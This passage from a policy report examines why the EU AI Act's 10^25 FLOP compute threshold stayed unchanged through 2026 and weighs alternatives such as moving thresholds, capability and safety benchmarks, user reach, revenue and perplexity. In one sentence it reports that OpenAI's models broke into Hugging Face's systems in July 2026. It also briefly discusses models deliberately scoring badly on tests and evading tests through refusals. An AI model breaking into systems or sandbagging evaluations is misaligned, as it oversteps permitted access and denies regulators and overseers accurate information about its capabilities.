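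Like Heim and Koessler, they accept that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold and that society's growing ability to cope is a reason to raise it. They also see the regulator's limited capacity as a reason to raise it, because any reduction would greatly increase the number of models to assess. They are less worried about efficient models falling below a higher threshold, since the Commission can still designate them.

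Erben and colleagues also recommend that the regulator, advised by technical experts, review the threshold twice a year. Each review would cover how many models the threshold captures, how much recent models have improved and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient. The procedure for changing the threshold takes five to nine months, so the Commission could easily start a second review before the change from the first took effect. Twice-yearly reviews would be useful for monitoring, but the Commission could hardly change the threshold more than once a year.

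The recommendation of 10^26 is tentative. The same study says 10^25 may be reasonable, depending on the regulator's goals, and finds no clear answer on where to set the threshold. It also asks the authorities how many models they can realistically evaluate. Without that figure, it is hard to say how many models would be manageable.

The counts suggest that 10^26 would have been too high at first. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, only two of the 33 models had estimates above that level, and another eight had no numerical estimate. A threshold of 10^26 would therefore have covered between two and ten models and left out much of the state of the art at the time. Epoch AI's median projection was for about 10 models above 10^26 at the start of 2026 and about 30 a year later. If that was right, the total would have been between 10 and 20 for roughly the first two-thirds of 2026, and a 10^26 threshold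 would already cover more models than the study wanted.

A single tenfold increase is also crude. Raising the threshold to about 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have exempted the models closest to the current threshold while keeping more of the leading ones covered, though uncertain compute estimates make it hard to say exactly which.

The editors write that the study's recommendations are the authors' opinion and not the Commission's position. The four authors don't each endorse every claim in the study. The Commission's Joint Research Centre did, however, manage the pool of 15 outside experts behind this series of studies, in close collaboration with the AI Office.

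### What had happened by December 2026

In July 2025 the Commission intended to brief national governments on its plans for the threshold, and Bertuzzi reported that it would do so at the AI Board's meeting on 18 September. The Commission's list of Board meetings includes none in September. The next meeting took place on 24 October, and no public proposal followed.

The Commission preferred to keep the threshold out of its wider simplification of EU digital law. That simplification became the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025.

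In early February 2026, the Commission drew up an internal list of priorities for secondary legislation under the Act. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on MLex's account of the list, a review of the compute threshold was among the year's priorities, but the criteria for systemic risk were "de-prioritised". These are probably the designation criteria in Annex XIII, which the Commission can also update by delegated act. It was unclear whether the Commission would still do any work on the de-prioritised items in 2026.

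In April, however, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission hadn't committed to an update, despite requests from experts and governments. The review was still open in May.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) became law in July. The European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act, which includes the Omnibus's changes as of 27 July, still has 10^25 in Article 51. The Commission labels passages that the Omnibus amended, and Article 51 has no label.

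The Omnibus doesn't appear to have changed Annex XIII either, though the evidence is less direct. Its main changes were to the rules for high-risk uses of AI, and they don't help a provider whose model is just over 10^25 FLOP. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls these changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly postponed deadlines. Systems used in areas such as hiring got an extra 16 months, until December 2027.

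In theory, a delegated act could have changed the threshold after 27 July. For the normal objection period to be over by now, the Commission would have had to send the act to the Parliament and the Council by early September, and there is no sign that it did. The Board, whose job includes discussing draft delegated acts, met on 17 September and 18 November, but the documents it has endorsed are about codes of practice, medical devices and technical standards. It may have discussed the threshold without endorsing anything.

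As of 5 December 2026, the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. The Commission has not adopted a delegated act to change it, and apparently has not published a draft or held a public consultation on one. The review might be well advanced inside the Commission, but outsiders can't tell.

### What changed on 2 August 2026?

The threshold didn't change when enforcement began, but exceeding it now has more serious consequences. The Commission can demand information, test models, require a provider to reduce risks, impose fines, and restrict a model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it.

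In practice, the change has been gradual. The European Commission calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if those discussions aren't enough.

The Commission's first priority for secondary legislation in 2026 was a set of procedural rules for these powers. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* describes a draft that would let the Commission gather information before opening formal proceedings. The Commission could also order urgent interim measures at that stage if there was a risk of serious damage to health or safety.

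The new powers also make designation more realistic. If the AI Office suspects that a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP rivals the best models, it can now ask the provider for test results or run its own tests, instead of having to rely on published benchmarks.

### Why hasn't the number moved?

The Commission doesn't seem to have explained the delay publicly. Some conditions that could have caused it are well documented, but any link between them and the delay is an inference.

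Published figures show a shortage of staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates the models has 36 people. Those who drafted the code's safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the AI Safety unit. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. A simple extrapolation suggests that 60 to 70 models worldwide are now above the threshold, which would mean about one person for every two models. The real workload is lighter because not all of those models are sold in the EU.

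A shortage of staff may give the Commission a reason to raise the threshold, since it would then have fewer models to supervise. But it could also make an increase less likely if the same few people have to prepare the change while setting up enforcement. Those who drafted the safety chapter noticed that AI Office staff constantly faced urgent deadlines and that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier. The February list, with enforcement procedures at the top, fits this explanation fairly well.

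The AI Office may also see little need to change the threshold quickly, because it can concentrate on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and leave a weaker model at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP alone. Such informal priorities would solve the office's workload problem but wouldn't give the smaller provider legal certainty. There is no public evidence that the Commission has reasoned this way.

France and Germany have pressed for a higher threshold, and there has been American hostility to EU digital rules. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the US administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. Bertuzzi (2026) also reported, in *EU govts closing in on AI law revision*, that during the Omnibus talks national governments wanted to limit the AI Office's enforcement powers.

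Almost all of this pressure favours a higher threshold or lighter enforcement, so it can explain why the Commission hasn't lowered the threshold but not why it hasn't raised it. One guess is that the Commission didn't want to appear to weaken the rules to please Mistral or Washington. Another is that relaxing the rules for advanced models would have been hard to defend in the weeks after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, even if those models had stayed in the upper tier.

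Regnier wanted benchmarks to supplement the threshold, but there is no agreed way to measure capability. The Joint Research Centre's series editors write that there is no clear scientific consensus yet on many of these questions. The industry submission prefers capability tests in principle, but accepts that today's benchmarks cannot provide legal certainty because they change too quickly and are too easy for the best models.

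This makes it riskier to raise the threshold. At 10^26 FLOP, more capable models would fall below it, and the Commission would have to find them by testing. It may be waiting until it can do that reliably. But it doesn't need a perfect test to change the compute threshold modestly, and Article 51(3) allows it to change the number first and add benchmarks later.

The lack of an agreed aim is probably at least as important. Leaving the threshold at 10^25 lets the Commission avoid choosing between monitoring the most advanced models and covering efficient ones. This could plausibly explain why the review has lasted so long, though nothing the Commission has published confirms it.

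## What could replace or supplement a fixed compute number?

No single alternative does everything a compute threshold does. The best-supported option is to keep compute as a first filter, raise the threshold as training runs grow, and add capability tests. A developer's size is the only alternative here that a regulator can know before training starts, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do.

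| Alternative | Known before release? | Can the regulator check it? | Does it track risk? | How many models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold tied to the largest training run | Yes, before training | About as well as 10^25 FLOP | Only for the newest capabilities | About 15 new ones a year |
| Capability benchmarks | Yes, after training | Yes, by rerunning the tests | Better than compute, if the tests work | Depends on the cut-off |
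| Safety benchmarks | Yes, after training | Partly | Directly, but only for risks with good tests | Unknown |
| Number of users | No | Mostly relies on providers' reports | Bias more than catastrophic misuse | Only the most popular |
| Developer's revenue | Yes, before training | Yes, from company accounts | Weakly | Those of a few companies |
| Perplexity | Yes, after training | Yes, with access to the model | Partly | Depends on the cut-off |

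Several of these proposals come from six outside studies that the Joint Research Centre (2025) announced in October, including the compute study by Erben and colleagues.

### A threshold that moves with the largest training run

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning describe a threshold that a regulator could reset every three months. The rules would cover any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest model at the start of that period. With Grok 4 as the largest, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

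They forecast how many new models a year such a rule would cover from 2025 to 2028:

| Distance from the largest run | Median forecast for each year | Full span of the 90% ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of about 3 | 6 to 8 | 2 to 17 |
| Within a factor of 10 | 14 to 16 | 6 to 35 |
| Within a factor of about 30 | 20 to 24 | 11 to 55 |

The medians hardly move, whereas their medians for 10^25 FLOP imply 22 new models in 2025 and 48 in 2028.

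A rough calculation shows why. Let T be all the compute that developers use in a year to train the models they release. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, the largest run typically takes about 16% of T, and all the models within a factor of ten of it together take about 90%. If the average model in that group uses 40% as much compute as the largest, the number of models is:

0.9T ÷ (0.4 × 0.16T) ≈ 14

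If total training compute quadruples, each model's compute and a relative threshold both grow fourfold, so the number of models above the threshold stays the same. A fixed threshold doesn't grow, so the extra compute pushes more models over it.

The steadiness therefore depends partly on the assumption that those shares stay the same. If the largest run took only 5% of the total, the same calculation would give 45 models, and at 50% it would give four or five. The real count has varied from year to year. Kumar and Manning found 7 models within a factor of ten of the largest in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Their estimate for 2024 rises to 31 because they took GPT-4o as that year's largest model, which was smaller than Gemini 1.0 Ultra from the year before. If the largest runs stop growing, other developers catch up and the count rises.

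The main drawback of a moving threshold is that older capabilities drop out of the upper tier even if they are still dangerous. With the threshold at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a new model trained with 4 × 10^25 would fall below it. If training efficiency triples every year, that model would be about as capable in December 2026 as one trained with 10^27 FLOP in December 2023, which is 20 times what Gemini 1.0 Ultra used. Whether this matters depends on what makes a model risky. If the danger lies in capabilities that nobody has studied yet, it makes sense to follow the largest training runs. But a particular ability, such as helping someone make a weapon, doesn't become safer when a better model appears. The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so a moving threshold would fit the legal text quite well.

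A threshold tied to the largest training run would not help capture efficient models. If Gemini 1.0 Ultra was still the largest run in January 2025, the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4.1 × 10^24, would have fallen just below it, and the gap would have widened since.

Erben and colleagues also warn that developers couldn't be sure what the threshold would be when they finished a model, and that a leading company could influence it by choosing what to disclose. If a company announced a run of 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^27, and every rival just below that level would be free of the upper-tier duties. Tying the threshold to the general trend in large training runs, or publishing its expected range in advance, would make such influence harder. Publishing the range would also help companies whose training runs take two to six months.

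It is unclear whether the Commission could use a delegated act to replace the number with a formula, but it could get much of the same effect by raising the number about once a year.

### Capability benchmarks

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests combining several benchmarks into one score and comparing it with a reference model's score. The regulator would choose the reference model, and any model that scored at least as well would count as having high-impact capabilities.

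Their six suggested benchmarks cover general knowledge, difficult science questions, mathematics, short programming tasks, longer software work and machine-learning engineering. They tried the method on 33 models, using only the first four benchmarks. They weighted the benchmarks using principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the combination of scores that best separates the models.

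A model's score is the weighted sum of its four results, minus 5.25. The science questions (GPQA-diamond) have the largest weight, 3.27, followed by general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) at 2.60, mathematics (MATH-level-5) at 2.30 and short programming tasks (HumanEval) at 1.98.

Each benchmark result is a fraction between 0 and 1. GPT-4o, which they used as the reference model for illustration, scored 0.99. The results differ strikingly from what the compute threshold gives:

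| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Score | At least GPT-4o's score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | 1.83 | Yes |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | No | 1.11 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | 0.52 | No |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 (estimate) | Yes | 0.49 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.1 × 10^24 | No | −2.66 | No |

For the first four models, the benchmark gives the more sensible result. It includes the efficient models and excludes the older or less efficient ones, which no compute threshold could do.

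The result for R1 is nonsense. One of the best reasoning models of its time finished third from last, behind a small Llama 2 model from 2023, because it kept running out of tokens before giving an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the trial as a proof of concept. Other entries also look wrong. The same small Llama 2 model is listed as solving 73% of the hardest mathematics problems, against 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hobbhahn and colleagues filled in a few missing results statistically, which may explain this. A regulator would have to be much more careful, since a badly run test could clear the kind of model that the compute threshold misses.

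To keep costs down, they propose testing in stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, the general knowledge test, would need no further testing. The others would be tested on science and mathematics, and only those that did well would take the more expensive tests. As a rule of thumb, they would avoid any benchmark that costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. R1 scored 50% on MMLU-Pro in the faulty trial, so under this procedure it would not have been tested further.

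Removing any one of the four benchmarks barely changed the ranking, so the choice of benchmarks matters less than one might expect. But benchmarks become outdated quickly, and according to the study, HumanEval, the programming test, was probably already too easy for the best models in 2025. The study recommends reviewing the benchmarks and the reference model every six months. By July 2025 it was suggesting OpenAI's o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 as more realistic reference models. The regulator could keep the number of covered models manageable by choosing a stronger reference model each time, though models with older capabilities would then no longer be covered, as also happens with a moving compute threshold.

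Developers could also deliberately make their models score badly. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage this, because customers look at the same scores. If the regulator got substantially better performance with the same method, they would also let it use its own result. Erben and colleagues are more doubtful, noting that scores depend on how the tester phrases the questions, that a low score doesn't prove an ability is absent, and that the tested model may differ from the one on sale.

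A regulator that relied only on benchmarks would also lose the early notice that a compute threshold provides.

Another of the six studies, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), proposes tests in four areas of mental ability, such as comprehension and logical reasoning, to decide whether a model is general-purpose. These tests could supplement the 10^23 FLOP criterion for the lower tier, but they aren't meant to identify systemic risk, and the paper sets no pass mark.

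### Safety benchmarks

A general capability score can miss a specific danger, because a model might be mediocre overall and still give good advice on carrying out cyberattacks. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) therefore proposes a "dual-trigger" system that combines capability scores with tests for harmful behaviour.

All general-purpose models would first take cheap capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Those that scored high enough, showed a warning sign or were meant for high-risk fields such as medical diagnosis would then face more expensive tests for specific dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons.

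Tests for dangerous capabilities come closest to measuring what regulators worry about, but many aren't ready. Vanschoren considers cybersecurity tests quite mature, but says tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. He also notes that developers use their own safety frameworks without common standards, and that fixed tests can miss problems that human experts find by attacking a model.

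A more basic problem with using safety benchmarks to decide which models belong in the upper tier is that a very capable model could avoid the tier by learning to refuse dangerous requests. This could happen if a model had to trigger both parts of Vanschoren's test, but Vanschoren doesn't make clear whether it must trigger both or only one. Exempting such a model would contradict the Commission's view that safeguards don't justify an exemption. It would be especially risky for open-weight models, because users can train the refusals away. Safety tests seem more useful for adding models that look harmless on general benchmarks and for checking models already in the tier.

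### Number of users

Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, a model's reach is already a separate ground for systemic risk if it gives the model a significant impact on the EU market.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot but not someone who reads an article the chatbot wrote. Each company that offers access to a model, even one developed by another company, would report its monthly user count to the regulator, which would add up the counts for each model.

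Röttger and colleagues suggest two thresholds for the number of users. A company would have to report once it had perhaps thousands of users, so hundreds of companies would probably have to report. Reach would count towards a model's systemic risk only at a much higher number, perhaps millions. They can't give exact numbers because there is very little public data on how many people in the EU use each model, so they suggest collecting reports for several months before setting the thresholds.

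They reject surveys because people often don't know which model they are using. They also reject counts of downloads and internet searches, which measure popularity rather than use. Some double counting would remain, for instance when one person uses the same model through two companies, but they expect its effect to be negligible.

User numbers track a different kind of risk from compute. Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned with bias, such as a political slant that is trivial in one conversation but could shift public opinion across millions. They think reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but that its milder harms are almost certainly happening already. User counts would never reveal that a model helps a handful of people build a weapon. Reach could therefore justify duties on bias and misinformation, but it would be odd for it to trigger the upper tier's cybersecurity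 duties, which exist mostly because of dangerous capabilities.

User numbers also come late. The provider of a popular chatbot can switch all its users to a new model overnight, so the model could have millions of users before the first monthly report.

### Rules for large developers

A regulator could also base its rules on the company instead of the model. Two American state laws combine the two approaches. One of them, California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Smaller developers above the compute threshold must still publish basic information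 about new models and report serious incidents.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two figures. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Revenue is easy to check, and a company knows it before it plans a training run. A revenue threshold would also exempt small firms and universities, which the EU exempts only indirectly, through the cost of computation. But a start-up can raise billions from investors and train a leading model before it sells much. Similarly, Röttger and colleagues prefer user counts to company size because a small company can have many users.

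Requiring developers to meet both conditions also means that fewer of them owe the full duties. That helps if the concern is that the rules cover too many companies. It doesn't help to cover efficient models such as DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with about 4% of the compute threshold in either law.

The bill that the New York legislature first passed, in June 2025, used spending instead of revenue, covering developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation for frontier models. It also treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computation. That rule addresses a gap in the EU's method, which doesn't count the larger model's training compute toward the distilled model's total.

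Erben and colleagues consider cost thresholds feasible but see little advantage in them. It is hard to agree on whether to include costs such as salaries and failed experiments. A fixed amount of money also buys about 35% more computation each year. A limit of $7 million, roughly the cost of 10^25 FLOP in 2024, would allow about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP three years later. The amount of computation allowed would rise automatically, but much more slowly than the largest training runs have grown.

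In the EU, a revenue test would probably need a new law, since Article 51 classifies models and not companies.

### Perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, with perplexity as the shared measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, on 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how capable their systems become, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

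Perplexity depends on the probability, p, that a model gives to each token that really comes next in a text:

Perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

A threshold based on perplexity would measure how well a model predicts text, which is what developers train base models to do. The scaling laws behind compute thresholds describe the same ability. Perplexity also improves with better data and methods, so a developer couldn't avoid the threshold just by training more efficiently.

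Perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, though. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 have the same base-model perplexity because they share a base model, but R1 is much better at reasoning.

A limit on perplexity would restrict the main training run but not reinforcement learning, which could lead companies to do more of the latter. The EU's threshold is better in this respect because it counts the compute used for both.

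Perplexity also looks easy to game. A developer could make the model less confident without changing which token it ranks first. Lowering the probability of each correct token this way from 80% to 40% would double perplexity from 1.25 to 2.5. A tester who could see the probabilities could correct for this trick, but probably not for every other one.

The limits that OpenAI's leaders want also differ in purpose from the EU's threshold. They are meant to make companies put safeguards in place before each step up in capability, while the threshold is used to identify models for closer supervision. The Commission could in principle add perplexity to the indicators it uses, but the benchmark score that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose would capture more of what reinforcement learning adds.

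### Keeping compute as a first filter

The main argument for keeping a compute threshold is that a regulator can apply it before training and then focus its limited staff on the models most likely to matter. Erben and colleagues would rely on individual designation to cover efficient models below the threshold, and would lower it only as a last resort.

A combined system could work like this:

1. Providers notify the Commission before training if they expect to exceed a compute threshold, which the Commission raises regularly.
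2. When the model is finished, the provider runs a standard set of benchmarks. A clearly weak model leaves the upper tier quickly.
3. Models below the threshold but above a lower level, such as 10^24 FLOP, take only the cheap first-stage tests. The AI Office examines any that do surprisingly well and can designate them.

Under these rules, Llama 3.1 405B would probably have left the upper tier and DeepSeek-V3 would have come up for examination. The third step would cover more models, but it needn't require many more staff if providers run the tests. At the end of 2023, Kumar and Manning counted 19 notable models above 10^24 FLOP, including 4 above 10^25, so 15 would have needed the cheap tests. That number would be much higher now, but the AI Office could start with scores developers already publish. The Commission might need new powers to make providers test models below the threshold.

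Compute would stop working even as a first filter if developers could keep making old base models much more capable with very little extra training. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this in 2025. OpenAI reportedly reused GPT-4o's base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, which is a step in that direction, but growing budgets for reinforcement learning suggest that such improvements still take a lot of compute.
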